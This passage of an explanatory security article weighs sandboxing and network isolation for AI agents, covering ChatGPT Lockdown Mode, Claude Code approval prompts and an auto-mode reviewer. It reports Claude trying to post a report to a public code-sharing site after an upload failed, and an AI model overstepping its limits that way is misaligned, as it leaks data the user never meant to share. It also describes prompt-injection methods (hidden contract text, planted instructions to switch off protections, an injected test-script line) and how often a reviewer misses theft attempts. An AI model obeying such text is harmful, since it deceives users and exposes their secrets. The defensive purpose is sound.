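OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but doesn't guarantee against it. It says the remaining risk comes from apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. Check Point found a way to get data out despite the mode, and OpenAI closed that gap on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a company that turns it on still has to configure its programming agents separately.

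The mode acts only on the last step of the attack, when data leaves. If an employee uploads the supplier's proposal to a locked chat, the white text still enters the model's context, and the model may follow it. Text planted in a cached web page has the same effect. The supplier can't receive the rival bids, but the employee may read that the supplier's bid meets every requirement when it doesn't.

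Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory either, and users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. A false statement saved during a locked chat could therefore resurface in an unlocked one, where live browsing works again. Planted text could also exploit the switch by making the model tell the user that the full price table appears only with the mode off. In a managed workspace, only a workspace owner can remove a member's Lockdown Mode role, which is safer for the same reason that a company should control its sandbox settings centrally.

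### Fewer interruptions

Closing the network also benefits users, because an agent that can do less harm needs less supervision. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic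 was also arguing for replacing approval prompts. But the stakes were the same throughout a session, so they don't explain the drop in refusals.

Many users choose to turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 48% of active command-line users have a standing rule that lets the agent run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python.

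A sandbox removes most permission prompts without removing the protection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing, with network access blocked by default, cut these prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than others. Both companies counted interruptions rather than leaks, so their figures show that sandboxing is more convenient but don't directly measure security.

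Cursor adds that sandboxed agents ask for permission mostly to access the internet, the request that matters most for data theft. Fewer prompts should help people notice a bad one, but if the testers' 17% refusal rate early in a session applied to these requests, users would still approve about five dangerous ones in six. This is another reason to have the sandbox refuse unlisted hosts instead of asking about them.

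Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Auto mode avoids this work by having a second model review risky actions. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. At the 5.7% rate, if an agent made three independent attempts at theft, at least one would get through about 16% of the time (1 − 0.943³). Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, but still recommends it as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute.

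Leaks of this kind can happen without an attacker. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it. A default-deny rule would have stopped it too, as long as the site was not on the allowlist.

### Security software that cannot see inside

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which records what programs do on their computers and raises an alarm if something looks like an attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's activity. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the security software out, so the software recorded only that a single program was running, not what happened inside it.

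Anthropic currently lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The delay matters because an attack often needs several tries. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises logging an agent's tool calls, since failed ones may reveal an attacker who is still refining the wording of the attack. If an administrator collects the logs once a day, the attacker has half a day on average before anyone could notice a failed call.

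Companies can recover some of this visibility by recording activity outside the virtual machine, such as at the proxy and the document store. Those records would show which hosts and files the agent used but not the commands it ran. Security software inside the virtual machine would record the commands, but it would need a connection to report them, which adds an entry to the allowlist.

Isolation can also be so inconvenient that the maker reverses part of it. Cowork at first ran local tool servers inside the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit, broke when the machine updated, and couldn't work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic moved them out and left administrators to decide which ones to allow. Air-gapped networks also get patches more slowly.

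### A coding agent in one repository

Whether a task can bear these costs depends largely on how many outbound paths it needs and who is at the other end of them. A programming agent that maintains the manufacturer's purchasing software needs four:

- calls to the model;
- downloads from one repository, and uploads to one branch of it;
- the software libraries that the project uses;
- occasionally, documentation on the web.

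A company can narrow all of them by running the model privately or checking the key on each call, restricting git to one repository and branch, supplying libraries from a read-only mirror, and providing documentation from a cache. Zed, a code editor, gives its agent's terminal and fetch tool even less access by default. They can't make network requests, write outside the project, or write to git's data folder.

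With those controls in place, the main remaining danger is the code the agent writes. For example, a library's documentation might contain hidden text telling the agent to add a line to the project's test script. The sandbox stops the agent from sending anything to the attacker, but the agent can still push the changed script to its own branch. Many companies have a build server that automatically tests every new branch, often with internet access and passwords for other systems. If the server runs the script, the added line can send out those passwords before anyone has read the change.

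The company should therefore run such tests without secrets and under the agent's own network rules, and have a person review the code before merging it. Git keeps earlier versions, so a developer can undo a harmful change if somebody notices it. These measures add a moderate burden, since the agent has to wait for the mirror to receive new libraries and an administrator has to add a rule whenever the project starts to use another service.

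### An analyst reading contracts

A legal analyst at the manufacturer wants an assistant to read 40 supplier contracts and list the notice periods, price clauses and liability limits. The files are already on the company's network and the analyst reads the answer on a screen, so the task needs no outbound path if the model runs in-house. If an outside provider runs the model, the only outbound path the task needs is the call to that model.

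This assistant can be isolated very strictly. It can have a token for only one folder, run tools and code without network access, and answer in plain text so that no browser fetches an image. A locked ChatGPT session with uploaded contracts comes close to this, although OpenAI still processes the documents.

The assistant can't look up live information, such as whether a supplier has gone bankrupt or whether the law on late payment has changed. The analyst can search for these things in a separate session that has no access to the contracts and save the results as a file for the assistant. This adds work, and the saved results may also contain planted text, but the assistant still can't send the contracts out.

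An isolated model can still give a wrong answer. A supplier could hide a sentence in a contract telling the model to report a notice period of 30 days when the visible text says 180. If the analyst believes the summary, the manufacturer may miss the cancellation date and pay for another year. Quoting the clause beside each figure makes the error easy to spot, provided that ordinary software, not the model, finds the quotation in the document. The analyst may also paste part of the summary into a letter to one supplier, which could disclose other suppliers' terms, so it is safer to draft letters with a token that gives access only to that supplier's contracts.

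### An assistant for mail and calendar

An assistant that reads a sales manager's incoming mail, answers routine questions and arranges meetings needs all three parts of the trifecta. Anyone who knows the manager's address can send text to the model, the mailbox contains private data, and the assistant has to send messages to outsiders to do its job.

An egress rule hardly helps. The assistant connects only to the company's mail server, which delivers each message to whatever address the message names. The company can limit the recipients, but every useful limit leaves a gap:

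- If the assistant can write only to colleagues, it can't answer customers.
- If it can write only to people in the manager's address book, it can't answer a new customer, and an attacker may already be in the book.
- If it can only reply to the person who wrote, it can send the data to the attacker, because the attacker wrote.

The same result follows from the rule of thumb that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it reads. A stranger can only send the manager a message, not search the manager's mailbox or send mail in the manager's name. An assistant with the stranger's privileges could summarise the stranger's mail for the manager and do nothing else.

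Calendar replies leak information even if the model follows only its user's instructions. An outsider could send 80 invitations, one for each half-hour of a 40-hour working week, and learn from the acceptances and refusals when the user is busy. Restricting where the assistant can send data doesn't prevent this, because it is supposed to send these replies. Limiting the number of replies to each sender would slow the leak.

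In the tightest useful arrangement, the assistant writes drafts and the manager sends them, so the manager still has to handle every message. The mail program should block outside images, including in the drafts. People may read drafts more carefully than requests to run commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. However, users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice a customer list hidden in a polite reply.

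| | Coding agent in one repository | Analyst reading contracts | Mail and calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound paths the task needs | Model, one repository, libraries, some documentation | None with an in-house model, otherwise the model call | Mail and invitations to almost anyone, and the model call |
| Tightest workable isolation | Private model or key check, one writable branch, library mirror, cached documentation, tests without secrets | No network for tools, token for one folder, plain-text answers | Drafts only, limited mailbox access, no outside images |
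| Main cost | Upkeep of rules and waiting for new libraries | No live information | The manager still sends every message |
| Leak that remains | Secrets in pushed code, if others can read the branch | Text that the analyst passes on | Private data in a draft that the manager approves |
| Damage that remains | Harmful code that passes review | Wrong summary | Misleading drafts and missed messages |

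If the manager lets the assistant send mail unattended, limited credentials can still reduce the damage. They might let the assistant read only the current conversation and meeting times but not titles. Its replies would be worse, because it couldn't check what the manager promised a customer last month.

### What governments recommend

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

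The guidance recommends dividing systems into segments to limit the damage from one failing agent, keeping high-risk agents in separate domains, and preventing agents from writing to logs so that a compromised agent can't erase the record of what it did. It also recommends monitoring an agent's internal operations as well as its inputs and outputs, which is hard for a company whose security software can't see inside the virtual machine.

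The agencies describe an invented case much like the purchasing assistant, except that the agent can also approve payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and through it gains the agent's access to contracts and payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies also give two examples of excessive permission that apply to the sales manager: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox.

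The agencies recommend that a person approve actions for which an error would have serious consequences, such as network egress, but this fits poorly with the evidence on approval prompts. If an agent asks its user about every new connection, the user will probably approve nearly all of them. The advice works better if an administrator approves each destination once, before the agent starts, and the sandbox refuses the rest. This also agrees with the agencies' rule that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

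Limiting agents to non-sensitive work would rule out the contract analyst, whose task suits network isolation best. This limit is stricter than preventing theft requires, because an assistant that cannot send data outside the network can read secrets without leaking them. But the agencies are also worried about mistakes, and isolation would not stop the analyst from getting a notice period wrong.

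David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully fixed, because models don't separate instructions from data. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, rather than reliance on filters that try to keep malicious text away from the model, and he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He doesn't discuss network isolation specifically, but he writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model. By that reasoning, the sales manager has to decide whether automatic replies are worth the risk of an occasional stolen conversation.

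His comparison with SQL injection is a reason to decide early. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few were protected. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He expects a similar wave if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for injection.

The joint guidance also suggests looking for a simpler solution before using an agent for repetitive work. The sales manager could put a booking page on the company's website, where customers choose a free time. The page would still reveal when the manager is free, but it would arrange most of the meetings without a model that reads strangers' mail.
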